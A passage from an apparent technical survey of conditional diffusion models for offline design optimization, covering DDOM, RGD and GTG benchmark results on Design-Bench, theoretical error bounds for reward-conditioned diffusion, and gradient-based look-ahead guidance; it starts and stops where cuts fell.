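wᵢ = |Bᵢ| / (|Bᵢ| + K) · exp(−(y_max − yᵢ)/τ),

where |Bᵢ| is the number of designs in the bin, yᵢ the score at its midpoint, y_max the best score in the data, and K and τ are constants. The first factor reduces the weight of nearly empty bins. The second is the exponential weight of a reward tilt with λ = 1/τ. Designs with the same score get the same weight, so a perfect network would learn the same conditional distributions with or without the weights. A limited network becomes more accurate at high scores, at the expense of low ones. The weights also change the unconditional model that guidance needs. DDOM learns it by hiding the score on 15 percent of training examples, and because these carry the same weights, the base distribution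 is already tilted toward high scores.

DDOM sets the requested score to y_max because the best achievable score is unknown. It then draws 256 designs using classifier-free guidance with w = 3 (in the convention used here).

The strong guidance was essential. When Krishnamoorthy and colleagues averaged the scores of 512 samples on a superconductor design task, plain conditioning (w = 1) did very poorly. They note that conditional diffusion models often don't fully use their condition, so guidance may be compensating for a defect in the network.

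### A test in two dimensions

The Branin function takes two numbers and has three equally high peaks. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues drew 5,000 points at random from its domain, deleted the top-scoring tenth, and trained DDOM on the rest. They then requested a range of scores and generated 256 points for each. Some of these points scored higher than every point left in the data. The average score stayed close to the requested score up to the dataset maximum. Both the best and the average score peaked when the requested score was about equal to that maximum, and declined beyond it. The next section covers an error bound for reward-conditioned diffusion that helps explain this decline.

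The shape of the problem probably explains the success. The deleted points form patches around the three peaks, and the best remaining points lie along the edges of those patches. Requesting the dataset maximum produces samples near those edges, and small errors move some of them inward, where values are higher, and others outward, where values are lower. The best sample can therefore beat the data even though the average only matches the request. This is a favourable case because the better designs lie right next to known good ones.

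The superconductor task has 86 dimensions instead of two. Its average score also rose with the requested score up to about the dataset maximum, then tapered off.

### Scores on Design-Bench

Design-Bench, which Brandon Trabucco and colleagues published in 2022, is the standard benchmark for offline design. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues used six of its tasks. Scores are scaled to give the worst design in a larger hidden dataset 0 and the best 1, so a new design can score above 1. The table shows the best score among 256 proposals, averaged over five runs.

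| Task | Source of the score | Best in data | DDOM | Best of seven baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 (DNA, 8 letters) | Lookup table | 0.439 | 0.971 | 0.981 |
| TF Bind 10 (DNA, 10 letters) | Lookup table | 0.467 | 0.688 | 0.679 |
| Superconductor | Learned model | 0.399 | 0.560 | 0.504 |
| Ant (robot body) | Simulation | 0.565 | 0.957 | 1.436 |
| D'Kitty (robot body) | Simulation | 0.884 | 0.926 | 0.948 |
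| ChEMBL (molecules) | Learned model | 0.605 | 0.633 | 0.653 |

DDOM came first on two tasks and had the best average rank of the eight methods, 2.8. CMA-ES, an evolutionary search, had a higher mean score (0.816 to DDOM's 0.787), but only because of the Ant task, where its results varied greatly between runs. The training weights made the most difference on Ant, raising DDOM's best score from 0.888 to 0.960.

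When Krishnamoorthy and colleagues trained DDOM on only 1 percent of the superconductor designs, about 170, its best proposal still had a predicted critical temperature of 83 kelvin, compared with 74 for the best design in the full dataset. When they trained it on 90 percent, its best proposal had a predicted critical temperature of 102 kelvin.

### The best design and the typical design

All of these scores are for the best design in a batch, which makes sense for a laboratory that can test 256 candidates and keep the best one. But such a score depends on the batch's spread as well as its average. If the designs' scores follow a bell curve, the best of 128 lies about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 256 about 2.8. A method can improve its benchmark score by producing more varied designs, even if their average gets worse.

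TF Bind 8 shows how lenient the measure can be. The task has 65,536 possible DNA sequences of eight letters, and its dataset is the lower-scoring half. A sequence chosen at random has about an even chance of beating everything in the data, and a batch of 128 random sequences will almost certainly include one that does.

In *Robust Guided Diffusion for Offline Black-Box Optimization*, Chen, Beckham and colleagues (2024) reran DDOM with batches of 128 and reported the median design as well as the best. The table also shows their extension of DDOM, Robust Guided Diffusion (RGD). Rosenbrock is a mathematical test function of 60 variables, and NAS is the task of designing a neural network that classifies images.

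| Task | Best in data | DDOM, best | DDOM, median | RGD, best | RGD, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.495 | 0.295 | 0.515 | 0.308 |
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.940 | 0.590 | 0.968 | 0.684 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.935 | 0.870 | 0.943 | 0.874 |
| Rosenbrock | 0.518 | 0.789 | 0.640 | 0.797 | 0.644 |
| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.957 | 0.553 | 0.974 | 0.557 |
| TF Bind 10 | 0.467 | 0.657 | 0.488 | 0.694 | 0.545 |
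| NAS | 0.436 | 0.745 | 0.367 | 0.825 | 0.371 |

DDOM's best design beat the best design in the dataset on all seven tasks, but its median design did so on only four. On those four, the median design must also be better than the typical training design, so steering clearly worked. On Superconductor, D'Kitty and NAS, the median fell short of the dataset maximum, which is the score DDOM requested. The median may still be better than the average training design on these tasks. The average score on Superconductor rose with the requested score, which suggests that it is, but the benchmark doesn't make that comparison.

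The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. On Superconductor, the reinforcement learning baseline REINFORCE had a lower best score than RGD (0.481 against 0.515) but a much higher median (0.463 against 0.308). Someone who could make only one of the designs would do better with REINFORCE.

### Adding a proxy to control the guidance

DDOM has no explicit estimate of what would make a design better than those in its training data. Chen, Beckham and colleagues show in a two-variable example that its samples move toward the high-scoring region but stop short of it. A proxy can estimate which changes would improve a design, but it is unreliable in the very regions the search is meant to reach.

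RGD therefore lets the proxy change only the guidance scale. At each sampling step, the program estimates the finished design from the partly noised one and scores that estimate with the proxy. Before taking the step, it adjusts the scale in whichever direction would raise the predicted score. The direction of guidance still comes from the diffusion model, so the proxy can do little to make the design unrealistic. When Chen, Beckham and colleagues instead let the proxy's gradient move the sample directly, the best Ant design scored −0.006, compared with 0.940 for DDOM without a proxy.

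The diffusion model also helps to correct the proxy. The program climbs the proxy's gradient for 300 steps to find designs that it probably overrates. For each such design x, Bayes' rule gives a second opinion on the score y,

p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / p(x),

where the conditional and unconditional diffusion models supply p(x | y) and p(x). Further training pulls the proxy toward this distribution. On overrated Ant designs, the uncorrected proxy's mean squared error was 2.88, while that of the diffusion-based estimate was 0.13.

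Compared with DDOM, RGD raised the best score on every task, by between 0.008 and 0.080. The proxy noticeably improved the median score on two of the seven tasks, by 0.094 on Ant and 0.057 on TF Bind 10. On the other five, the median rose by no more than 0.013. Fixing the guidance scale at a higher value did not help on Ant or TF Bind 10, the two tasks tested, which suggests that adjusting the scale at each step matters.

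### Generating a whole path of improvements

A model trained on separate designs learns what good designs look like, but not which changes turn a mediocre design into a good one. Yun, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Guided Trajectory Generation with Diffusion Models for Offline Model-based Optimization*, tried to capture this information by training on sequences of designs. Their method, GTG, starts each sequence from a low-scoring design in the data. At each step, it picks at random from the current design's nearest neighbours that score above, or only slightly below, the best so far, until the path has 64 designs. The short steps keep the direction of improvement consistent.

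A diffusion model then learns to generate a whole path at once, conditioned on the sum of its designs' scores. To sample a path, GTG sets the first 32 designs to a segment of a path from the data and generates the other 32 with classifier-free guidance toward a high total score. 128 paths give 4,096 new designs. A proxy ranks them, and the top 128 form the batch.

On the Branin test with the top tenth removed, the best remaining point scored −6.0 and the true maximum was −0.40. GTG's best proposal averaged −0.49. On five Design-Bench tasks it had an average rank of 1.6 among 15 methods, again judged by the best of 128:

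| Task | GTG | DDOM, rerun by Yun and colleagues | DDOM, rerun for the RGD comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | 0.976 | 0.966 | 0.957 |
| TF Bind 10 | 0.698 | 0.666 | 0.657 |
| Superconductor | 0.519 | 0.476 | 0.495 |
| Ant | 0.963 | 0.321 | 0.940 |
| D'Kitty | 0.971 | 0.723 | 0.935 |

The two reruns of DDOM gave very different results on the robot tasks. Batch size can't be the main reason, because both reruns used batches of 128 designs, though Yun and colleagues report that performance dropped on several tasks when they cut the batch from 256 to 128. GTG's gain over the stronger rerun is between 0.02 and 0.04 on each task, about the same as RGD's.

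Modelling paths accounts for only part of that gain. Without the proxy's final selection, GTG's score fell from 0.976 to 0.920 on TF Bind 8 and from 0.963 to 0.927 on Ant. GTG also sets its target using the best achievable score, which it assumes the user knows. When Yun and colleagues used the dataset maximum instead, the score fell to 0.898 on Ant and 0.490 on Superconductor, but barely changed on the other three tasks. Setting the target much too high also made the results worse.

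### Conditional diffusion in 2026

Newer methods still use a generative model to keep proposals near the data, but look for something better to condition on than the highest recorded score. In *End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization*, Luna Gutierrez, Gundecha and colleagues (2026) optimize the requested score itself. They fix the starting noise and add no further randomness, so the finished design is a differentiable function of the requested score. They can therefore calculate how the proxy's score depends on the requested score and adjust the requested score by gradient descent, leaving both networks unchanged. This method had the best average rank in their comparison on four Design-Bench tasks. Chen, Beckham and colleagues had earlier optimized the requested score in a different way, with only small gains over DDOM on the two tasks they tested.

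Researchers have also used *diffusion language models*, which generate text by filling in masked words in any order. This suits DNA, where each letter's effect can depend on letters on both sides. *Diffusion Large Language Models for Black-Box Optimization* (2026) gives such a model a description of the task and the scored designs, and uses a tree search to guide how it fills in a new one. *Training Diffusion Language Models for Black-Box Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead fine-tunes the model. Each training prompt contains several scored designs, and the correct response is a design that scores higher than all of them, so the model learns to improve on the examples it receives without needing a target score. Reinforcement learning then rewards larger improvements. With datasets of around 500 designs, this method achieved state-of-the-art results on Design-Bench in a comparison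 that included DDOM and GTG, so DDOM is no longer the strongest method, at least when data is scarce. The main measure was still the best of 128 designs.

Whether the gains would hold in a laboratory depends on the task. TF Bind 8 scores are already measured results because, as Kim and colleagues explain, they come from a lookup table of earlier measurements of every possible sequence. But they also consider the search space so small that even simple gradient ascent does well. The Superconductor score is a prediction from a random forest model trained on known materials, and Kim and colleagues warn that proposals can exploit the errors of such learned evaluators. The evaluations of DDOM, RGD and GTG included no new laboratory measurements. Chen, Beckham and colleagues say they lacked access to a laboratory and that the benchmarks may not reflect harder problems such as designing protein drugs.

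## The first guarantee for reward-conditioned diffusion

The average score of DDOM's designs declined once Krishnamoorthy and colleagues requested scores above roughly the best in the data. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proved a bound on how far the average true reward of samples from a reward-conditioned diffusion model can fall below the target. They believe it is the first such guarantee for conditional diffusion. The bound loosens as the target rises, which helps explain why requesting a higher reward eventually stops improving the samples.

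### From a few labels to a conditional model

Yuan and colleagues assume that rewards are expensive to measure but unlabelled examples are plentiful. A laboratory designing proteins, for example, may have a huge collection of known structures and test results for only a small fraction of them. Call the number of unlabelled items n₁ and the number of labelled ones n₂. The method has four steps:

1. Fit a reward function f̂ to the n₂ labelled items by regression.
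2. Give each of the n₁ unlabelled items a *pseudo-label*, which is f̂(x) plus a little Gaussian noise that the proof needs.
3. Train a diffusion model on these items with the pseudo-label as an extra input.
4. Enter a target a and sample from the model.

The model therefore conditions on a proxy reward, which can be less noisy than the measurements themselves. In the bell-curve example, label noise reduced the average reward to 1.6 when the requested reward was 2. Regression averages out the noise over many items, so with enough labels, a pseudo-label of 2 means a true reward close to 2. However, any systematic error in f̂ affects every pseudo-label.

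### The assumptions

Each item x is a list of D numbers, but the realistic items all lie on a flat subspace of lower dimension d. Realistic items have the form x = Az, where z is a list of d hidden numbers and A is an unknown matrix with D rows and d perpendicular columns of length 1. The hidden numbers follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and a variance of at most 1 in every direction. Items outside the subspace are unrealistic, such as a protein that would not hold together.

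Write x∥ for the part of x that lies in the subspace and x⊥ for the part that sticks out of it. The true reward is

r(x) = θ · x∥ − H(‖x⊥‖),

where θ is a direction of length 1 within the subspace, and H is a penalty that is zero on the subspace and never decreases with distance from it.

The published formulas disagree on the sign of the penalty. In their main text, Yuan and colleagues add a function that never decreases with distance from the subspace, which would reward the model for leaving it. Their appendix subtracts the function, and only that version fits their bound and their discussion. *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization*, an extended version of the work by Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), adds a function that is never positive. That gives the right reward, but the error bound still adds the function's average, so a larger penalty would appear to shrink the error.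 The formulas below subtract a penalty H ≥ 0 from the reward and add its average to the error.

Under these assumptions, the average reward in the data is 0. In the simplest case, the hidden numbers are independent with variance 1, so the rewards in the data follow N(0,1) and a target of *a* is *a* standard deviations above the average. This is the bell-curve example with more dimensions. As in that example, the reward has no maximum and the exact conditional score is a linear function of the sample and the target, and both facts affect what the theorem can guarantee.

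### Three sources of error

Let P_a be the exact distribution of the items whose pseudo-label is a, and let Q be the distribution that the trained model actually produces. All items in P_a lie on the subspace, so none of them incurs a penalty, and their average predicted reward is a. (The noise in the pseudo-labels makes it slightly less than a, by about 1.5 percent when D is 64 and the predicted rewards have variance 1. The proof ignores this.) The suboptimality then splits into three parts:

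a − average of r under Q =
[average of f̂ − r under P_a]
+ [average of θ · x∥ under P_a − its average under Q]
+ [average of H under Q].

The theorem bounds each part separately.

**Reward-learning error.** The top line measures how much the fitted reward overrates the items at the target. In the simplest case the bound on it is, up to a constant factor,

√(a² + d) · √(d log n₂ / n₂).

The right-hand factor is the usual error of a regression with n₂ labels. The left-hand factor depends on the target because an error in the fitted direction θ causes a larger error in predicted reward for items far from the centre of the data, and a² + d is roughly the average squared distance of the items in P_a from that centre. With d = 16, raising the target from 0 to 4 increases the bound by a factor of about 1.4.

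This is essentially the known error bound for an *off-policy linear bandit*, a one-step decision problem in which a learner assumes that the reward is linear and learns from a log of someone else's choices and their rewards. The bound depends on d and not on D, as if the learner had known in advance which subspace the data occupied.

**On-subspace diffusion error.** The middle line compares the exact conditional distribution with the one that the diffusion model has learned. Yuan and colleagues bound it by

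DistroShift(a) · ((d²D + D²d)/n₁)^(1/6) · a.

DistroShift(a) measures how much worse the score network can be at the target than on its training data. Each network in the permitted class has a ratio between its average squared error on items with pseudo-label a and its average squared error over the whole training distribution. DistroShift(a) is the square root of the largest such ratio.

In a special case where the spread of the hidden numbers is known, the paper shows that DistroShift(a) is at most proportional to the larger of a and d. The error bound then grows linearly with a up to d and quadratically beyond it. With d = 16, raising the target a from 8 to 16 doubles the bound, and raising it from 16 to 32 quadruples the bound. The paper's interpretation is that the data stops covering the target well once a passes d.

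The paper's own derivation puts the change much earlier, at a target of √d, which is 4 when d = 16. It shows that DistroShift(a) is at most proportional to the larger of a and √d, and the paper then replaces √d with d, which is valid but looser. The final factor of a is also a simplification, because the proof has √(a² + d) there and absorbs the difference into factors of d that the notation omits. With those factors restored, the bound is roughly flat up to √d and quadratic beyond it, so a modest target does not make this error vanish.

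"Coverage" here also means something weaker than having plenty of data near the target. In the simplest case with d = 16, a target of 16 lies 16 standard deviations above the average. Fewer than one item in 10⁵⁷ has a reward that high, so no realistic dataset would contain one. The error stays under control because the exact score is linear and the theorem restricts the network to a matching form, so a line fitted near the centre remains fairly accurate far away. A more flexible network is not guaranteed to stay accurate there.

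**Off-subspace error.** The last line is the average penalty for unrealistic samples. To keep it small, Yuan and colleagues use a score network that compresses x to d numbers, processes them together with the target, and expands the result back to D numbers. The network then subtracts x and divides by the current noise variance. As the noise vanishes, this pulls the sample more and more strongly toward the subspace the network has learned. The network isn't given this subspace in advance, but learns it along with the score.

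The sample can still end up off the true subspace for two reasons. First, the learned subspace is slightly tilted, which moves a sample further off the true subspace the further it lies from the centre, so this error grows with the target. Second, the sampler stops at a time t₀, slightly before the noise reaches zero, because the score is hardest to estimate near zero noise. This leaves residual noise of about √(t₀D) in the sample. Stopping later would leave less noise but increase the on-subspace error. With the theorem's choice of t₀, the residual noise shrinks only as n₁^(−1/12), so halving it takes 4,096 times as much unlabelled data. How much these two errors reduce the reward depends on H, about which the theorem assumes very little.

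### Which targets promise an improvement

Rearranging the bound gives

average true reward ≥ a − (reward-learning error + on-subspace error + off-subspace error).

As with return-conditioned agents, samples can meet the target without improving on the data. The theorem guarantees an improvement only when the right-hand side exceeds the data's average reward, which is 0 here.

As an invented example, suppose the errors add up to ca² for some constant c. The guaranteed reward a − ca² rises until a = 1/(2c), where it is 1/(4c), and falls back to zero at a = 1/c. With c = 0.1, the best target is 5, which guarantees 2.5, and a target of 10 guarantees nothing better than the data. If there is also a fixed error of 1 that does not depend on the target, only targets between about 1.1 and 8.9 guarantee an improvement. If the fixed error is above 2.5, no target does. The theorem leaves its constants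 unspecified, so a user cannot calculate the best target and has to find it by trial or by a rule of thumb such as requesting the dataset maximum.

The falling part of this curve shows the guarantee weakening at high targets. The reward itself may also fall there, but the theorem does not prove that it will. If the model learned the conditional distribution exactly, the average reward would keep rising with the target, by the monotonicity result for conditioning.

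For any fixed target, the reward-learning and on-subspace errors go to zero as both datasets grow, and so does the off-subspace error if H rises gradually from zero. So in principle, enough data makes any target achievable, even one far above everything in the data. This depends on the reward staying linear at every level, whereas a superconductor's critical temperature or a robot's speed presumably has a limit. The amount of data needed also grows very quickly with the target. In the quadratic range, the on-subspace error is proportional to a² · n₁^(−1/6), so keeping it constant while doubling the target takes 4,096 times as much unlabelled data.

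Li and colleagues also compare the average reward of the samples with s, the average reward of the labelled items. Under conditions that make the diffusion errors negligible, they show that a target slightly above s gives samples with an average reward of at least s, with high probability. One condition is that n₁ grows faster than the cube of n₂, so ten times as many labels require more than a thousand times as many unlabelled items. The result guarantees only that the samples are no worse on average than the labelled data, although they describe it as provable improvement.

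### A simulation and an image model

Yuan and colleagues ran the method on artificial data with d = 16 and D = 64. The hidden numbers were independent with variance 1, and the penalty was five times the squared distance from the subspace. A sample at a distance of 1 therefore lost 5 units of reward, five times the standard deviation of rewards in the data.

At low targets, the average true reward rose almost in proportion to the target. At higher targets it levelled off and then fell. Over the same range, the samples moved farther from the subspace and the measured distribution shift grew. Individual rewards also varied more and were mostly below the target. These results fit the theorem, and because the true reward was known exactly, they show that the reward itself declined, not only that the guarantee weakened. The score network was a U-Net, a general architecture common in image generation,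 so it lacked the built-in linear extrapolation that protects the theorem's network at high targets.

Their other test used Stable Diffusion v1.5, a text-to-image model. For the true reward, they took an image-recognition network and replaced its last layer with random numbers. The resulting network happened to give higher scores to colourful natural scenes than to dull, monochrome ones. They used it to score the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection, added noise to the scores, and trained a proxy to predict these noisy scores from noised images.

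They did not retrain Stable Diffusion with the reward as an input. They added a guidance term during sampling, which follows from modelling the label as Gaussian around the proxy's prediction μ(x) with variance σ²:

∇ log pₜ(y = a | x) ≈ (1/σ²) · (a − μ(x)) · ∇μ(x).

The push is proportional to the distance between the target and the current prediction, so a higher target also acts as stronger guidance. When the prediction is 0, a target of 16 with 1/σ² = 25 gives the same push as a target of 1 with 1/σ² = 400. But as the prediction approaches 1, the push toward 1 fades while the push toward 16 continues.

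They tried targets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 with 1/σ² set to 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400, and generated 100 images from the prompt "A nice photo" for each combination. At every guidance level, a higher target raised the predicted reward but widened the gap between the predicted and true rewards. In a separate set of images with 1/σ² = 100 and targets from 2 to 10, the pictures became more colourful and their quality deteriorated as the target rose.

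The widening gap is what one would expect from reward-learning error. But the theorem assumes that the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same distribution, and in the experiment CIFAR-10 photographs differ from Stable Diffusion's output even without steering. Some of the gap may therefore be unrelated to the target, so its growth is more informative than its size. The experiment's guidance term also only approximates the conditional score, and nothing in it keeps the samples on a subspace. Later work addressed this last problem by redesigning the guidance.

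### Preference labels and a planning test

People often find it easier to say which of two pictures they prefer than to give each a score. Li and colleagues extend the theorem to labels of this kind using the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers x to x′ with probability

exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(x′))).

If one item has one more unit of reward than the other, the person chooses it about 73 percent of the time. The method fits the reward function that makes the observed choices most likely and then proceeds as before.

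Only the reward-learning error changes. It still shrinks as 1/√n₂, apart from logarithmic factors, where n₂ is now the number of comparisons. Coverage now depends on how much the two items in a pair differ, since comparing near-identical items reveals little about the reward. Li and colleagues conclude that preferences are almost as good as numerical labels, provided that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes and the reward is linear. Comparisons also don't determine the absolute level of the reward, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. A numerical target is therefore meaningful only if some convention fixes the zero point, and in the theorem the linear form of the reward does this.

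They also tested conditioning in a planning task, controlling a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. They reimplemented Decision Diffuser, an existing method in which a diffusion model generates a sequence of future states conditioned on a target return, and another network infers the actions that would produce those states. They trained on the medium-expert dataset from D4RL. The highest possible return on their scale was 400.

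At its best setting, the planner performed about as well as the leading methods Li and colleagues compared it with, or slightly better. Its achieved return, averaged over 10 episodes, began to fall once the target passed 320. That target is four-fifths of the maximum and still achievable, so the fall did not begin because the target was impossible. Li and colleagues plausibly attribute the fall to distribution shift, but the theorem does not cover this case. It concerns single items with a linear reward, while a planner makes a long series of decisions and can also fail because the second network chooses the wrong actions.

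### Weaker assumptions and slower rates

Because real rewards are rarely linear and real data is rarely Gaussian, Yuan and colleagues also prove a more general version. The reward on the subspace need only be smooth, and the hidden numbers can follow any distribution without heavy tails, provided that the conditional score changes gradually. The three-part split still holds, with DistroShift(a) now multiplying the learning errors. But DistroShift(a) no longer has an explicit formula, so the theorem does not show how fast the error grows with the target. The error also shrinks much more slowly as the amount of data grows.

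Fu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance*, obtain faster rates under different assumptions. They consider n items that all have noisy labels, so they need neither a separate reward model nor pseudo-labels. They train the network by the classifier-free method, but their analysis covers sampling with the conditional score alone (w = 1) and leaves out the larger guidance scales common in practice. For a reward that never exceeds L in absolute value, their bound on the suboptimality is, apart from logarithmic factors,

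T(a) · L · n^(−β/(d + 1 + 2β)),

where T(a) is a distribution-shift factor much like DistroShift(a), and β measures the smoothness of the conditional density. A density with β = 1 has roughly a bounded slope, and a higher β means that more of its derivatives are well behaved.

The table compares the rates for d = 16, ignoring logarithmic factors, the distribution shift and the off-subspace penalty.

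| Analysis | Data | Error shrinks as | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, linear reward | Labelled | n₂^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| Yuan and colleagues, linear reward | Unlabelled | n₁^(−1/6) | 64 times |
| Yuan and colleagues, reward with bounded slope | Labelled | n₂^(−1/18) | 260,000 times |
| Yuan and colleagues, reward with bounded slope | Unlabelled | n₁^(−1/33) | 8.6 billion times |
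| Fu and colleagues, β = 1 | Labelled | n^(−1/19) | 520,000 times |
| Fu and colleagues, β = 8 | Labelled | n^(−8/33) | 17 times |

Without smoothness, the general guarantees are far too weak to explain why diffusion models work with the amounts of data people have. Fu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the slow rates for unconditional distributions in their smoothness class, so these rates are not a defect of diffusion models in particular.

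The two analyses also count dimensions differently. Fu and colleagues assume that the data fills the whole space, so their d is the full number of coordinates. This assumption fails for the simulated data above, which has 64 coordinates but lies on a 16-dimensional subspace. Even if the data filled all 64 dimensions, their exponent at β = 1 would be 1/67, smaller than either exponent in the more general theorem of Yuan and colleagues. The result of Fu and colleagues is sharper for smooth, full-dimensional data, but it does not replace the earlier one.

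Their bound on the gap between the average reward and the target goes to zero as n grows, but this needs a qualification when labels are noisy. Their model conditions on the noisy measurement, so even the exact conditional distribution usually has an average reward below a high target, as in the bell-curve example. More data cannot remove that shortfall. The rate better describes how quickly the model's average reward approaches that of the exact conditional distribution, with the effect of label noise added separately.

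Some newer work drops the target reward instead of relaxing the assumptions about the data. In *Direct Distributional Optimization for Provable Alignment of Diffusion Models*, Kawata, Oko and colleagues (2025) optimize the output distribution directly for a general regularized objective, then correct the diffusion model's score so that it samples from the result. They prove that this procedure converges. The user chooses an objective to improve and does not have to guess which reward value is achievable. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) analyses classifier-free guidance together with reward-guided sampling, which likewise pushes toward higher reward during generation.

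## Adding the gradient of the reward during sampling

In their Stable Diffusion test, Yuan and colleagues raised the reward by adding a guidance term at each sampling step, but the term did nothing to keep the images realistic. In *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models*, Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2024) asked how to design the term so that samples gain reward while still resembling the training data, and how much reward such samples can reach. Their method uses a pre-trained diffusion model and works with any differentiable reward function f, so a user can change the reward without retraining the model.

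### The gradient at the noisy sample

The simplest choice is to add b·∇f(xₜ) to the score, where b sets the strength. This is *naive gradient guidance*.

Suppose the data lie in a plane, all on the horizontal axis, with horizontal positions drawn from N(0,1). The reward is (x₁ + x₂)/√2, so its gradient g points up and to the right at 45 degrees. Moving a point above the axis raises its reward but makes it unrealistic. The guidance pushes samples equally hard along the axis and away from it. The vertical component of the score, −x₂/hₜ, pulls them back toward the axis, where hₜ = 1 − αₜ² is the variance of the noise at time t.

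In their first proposition, Guo and colleagues consider a gradient perpendicular to the data subspace, like the upward half of this push. They conclude that if b never drops below b₀, the average sample ends up off the subspace by at least e^(−5/2) · b₀g, or about 0.08 b₀g.

However, the proof is flawed because it uses the noise level hₜ = 1 − exp(−√t) in a sampling equation that is correct only for hₜ = 1 − exp(−t). When the noise level matches the equation, the pull toward the line grows so fast at the end of sampling that it cancels any bounded push. For example, with b = 1 and an exact score, if sampling stops when the noise variance is 0.001, the average sample moves 1.41 along the line and only 0.006 off it. This agrees with a theorem in *A Gradient Guided Diffusion Framework for Chance Constrained Programming* (2025) that gradient guidance can leave the support of the data unchanged.

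Naive guidance still fails in practice because trained networks are not exact. *Landing with the Score* (Kharitenko, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a trained model's outputs spread slightly around the data, so a strong enough tilt carries samples far from the data. Suppose the outputs spread around the line with a standard deviation of 0.1. Exact tilting by λ then moves their average 0.007λ off the line, which is negligible at λ = 1 but is seven standard deviations at λ = 100.

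A second problem is that most reward networks are trained only on clean images. Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, note that such networks give no useful direction when their input is mostly noise.

### Predicting the finished sample

*Look-ahead guidance* evaluates the reward on a prediction of the finished sample instead. Many clean items x₀ could have produced a given noisy xₜ. For any one of them, the score of the added noise is −(xₜ − αₜx₀)/hₜ, and the score of the noised data is the average of this over all the possible x₀. Solving for the average x₀ gives *Tweedie's formula*:

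x̂₀ = E[x₀ | xₜ] = (xₜ + hₜ ∇ log pₜ(xₜ)) / αₜ.

The diffusion model has already learned the score, so this prediction needs only one run of the network.

To turn the prediction into guidance, Guo and colleagues start with a case they can solve exactly. The data are Gaussian, the reward is linear, g·x, and the label y is the reward plus Gaussian noise. Given xₜ, the label is then also Gaussian, with mean g·x̂₀ and a variance vₜ that does not depend on xₜ. So log p(y | xₜ) equals −(y − g·x̂₀)²/(2vₜ) plus a constant, and its gradient is the exact guidance term. For other data and rewards, they keep this form but make the strength βₜ adjustable:

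G(xₜ) = −βₜ ∇(y − g·x̂₀)² = 2βₜ (y − g·x̂₀) · Jᵀg.

Here y is a target reward and g is the gradient of f at a chosen point, so g·x is a linear approximation to the reward. The push is proportional to the gap between the target and the predicted reward, as in Yuan and colleagues' image test. The *Jacobian* matrix J describes how each coordinate of the prediction x̂₀ changes with each coordinate of xₜ.

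The Jacobian is what keeps the guidance inside the subspace. Let the data have the form x = Az, as in the previous section. The score then splits into a part along the subspace and a pull toward it:

∇ log pₜ(x) = A s(Aᵀx) − (x − AAᵀx)/hₜ,

where s is the score of the noised hidden numbers and AAᵀx is the point of the subspace nearest to x. Putting this into Tweedie's formula cancels everything off the subspace:

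x̂₀ = A [Aᵀxₜ + hₜ s(Aᵀxₜ)] / αₜ.

The prediction therefore depends only on where xₜ is along the subspace. Moving xₜ perpendicular to the subspace changes neither the prediction nor its reward, so the gradient with respect to xₜ has no component in that direction. In the two-dimensional picture, x̂₀ is (αₜx₁, 0), and the guidance is horizontal at every noise level even though the reward's own gradient is not.

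This holds for any reward gradient and any data distribution on a flat subspace, if the prediction is exact. A trained network only approximates the prediction, and its Jacobian may be even less accurate because training fits the score's values, not its derivatives. The subspace also extends far beyond the data. For example, a sample at x₁ = 50 is on the line, but no realistic dataset drawn from N(0,1) would contain a point near it.

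### Earlier uses of look-ahead guidance

*Diffusion Posterior Sampling for General Noisy Inverse Problems* (2022), or DPS, had already introduced this kind of guidance for tasks such as recovering a sharp image from a blurred one. DPS replaces the probability of the measurement given xₜ with its probability given the prediction x̂₀. This is an approximation, because x̂₀ is an average over many possible images, and for most rewards the reward of an average differs from the average reward. *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (2025) argues that in practice DPS is closer to maximizing the posterior, which means searching for the most probable image, than to following the conditional score.

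Bansal and colleagues applied the idea to off-the-shelf networks for matching text, recognizing faces, detecting objects and labelling the regions of an image. Raising the guidance strength often made sampling unstable, because the image moved away from realistic images faster than the denoiser could correct it. For some complex rewards, no strength gave both a realistic image and a good match. They had more success with *self-recurrence*, which adds noise back after a sampling step and repeats the step several times. When matching images to text, they performed each step eight times.

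### Guidance with a frozen model

Guo and colleagues also study how much reward look-ahead guidance can reach. Their procedure generates a batch of samples, computes the reward's gradient at the batch average, and uses that gradient as g for the next batch. It repeats this for K rounds without changing the diffusion model. The convergence theorem makes two main assumptions:

- **A concave reward.** The reward curves downward everywhere, so it has no inferior local peaks. Its gradient also changes at a rate of at most L, measured relative to the spread of the data.
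- **A linear score model.** The network's output is a linear function of x. Such a model treats the data as Gaussian, with the training set's mean μ and covariance Σ, whatever their real shape.

With suitable targets and strengths, the average sample after each round is

μₖ₊₁ = μ + (1/κ) Σgₖ,

where the target reward determines the positive number κ. If κ is greater than L, the average approaches the point in the subspace that maximizes

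f(x) − (κ/2) · (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

The second term penalizes moving away from the data, most strongly in directions where the data vary little. It penalizes a one-unit move 100 times as much where the variance is 0.01 as where it is 1. The penalty equals κ times the KL divergence between the Gaussian model and a copy centered at x. The full objective is therefore close to the one behind tilting, with λ = 1/κ, but it uses the reward of the average sample instead of the average reward.

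A one-dimensional example shows why κ must exceed L. Suppose the data distribution is N(0,1) and the reward is 10 − (x − 3)², which peaks at 3 and has L = 2. The rule then sets the next average to (6 − 2 × current average)/κ.

| κ | Average sample after rounds 1, 2, 3 | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5, 0.75, 1.125 | Settles at 1, where the reward is 6 |
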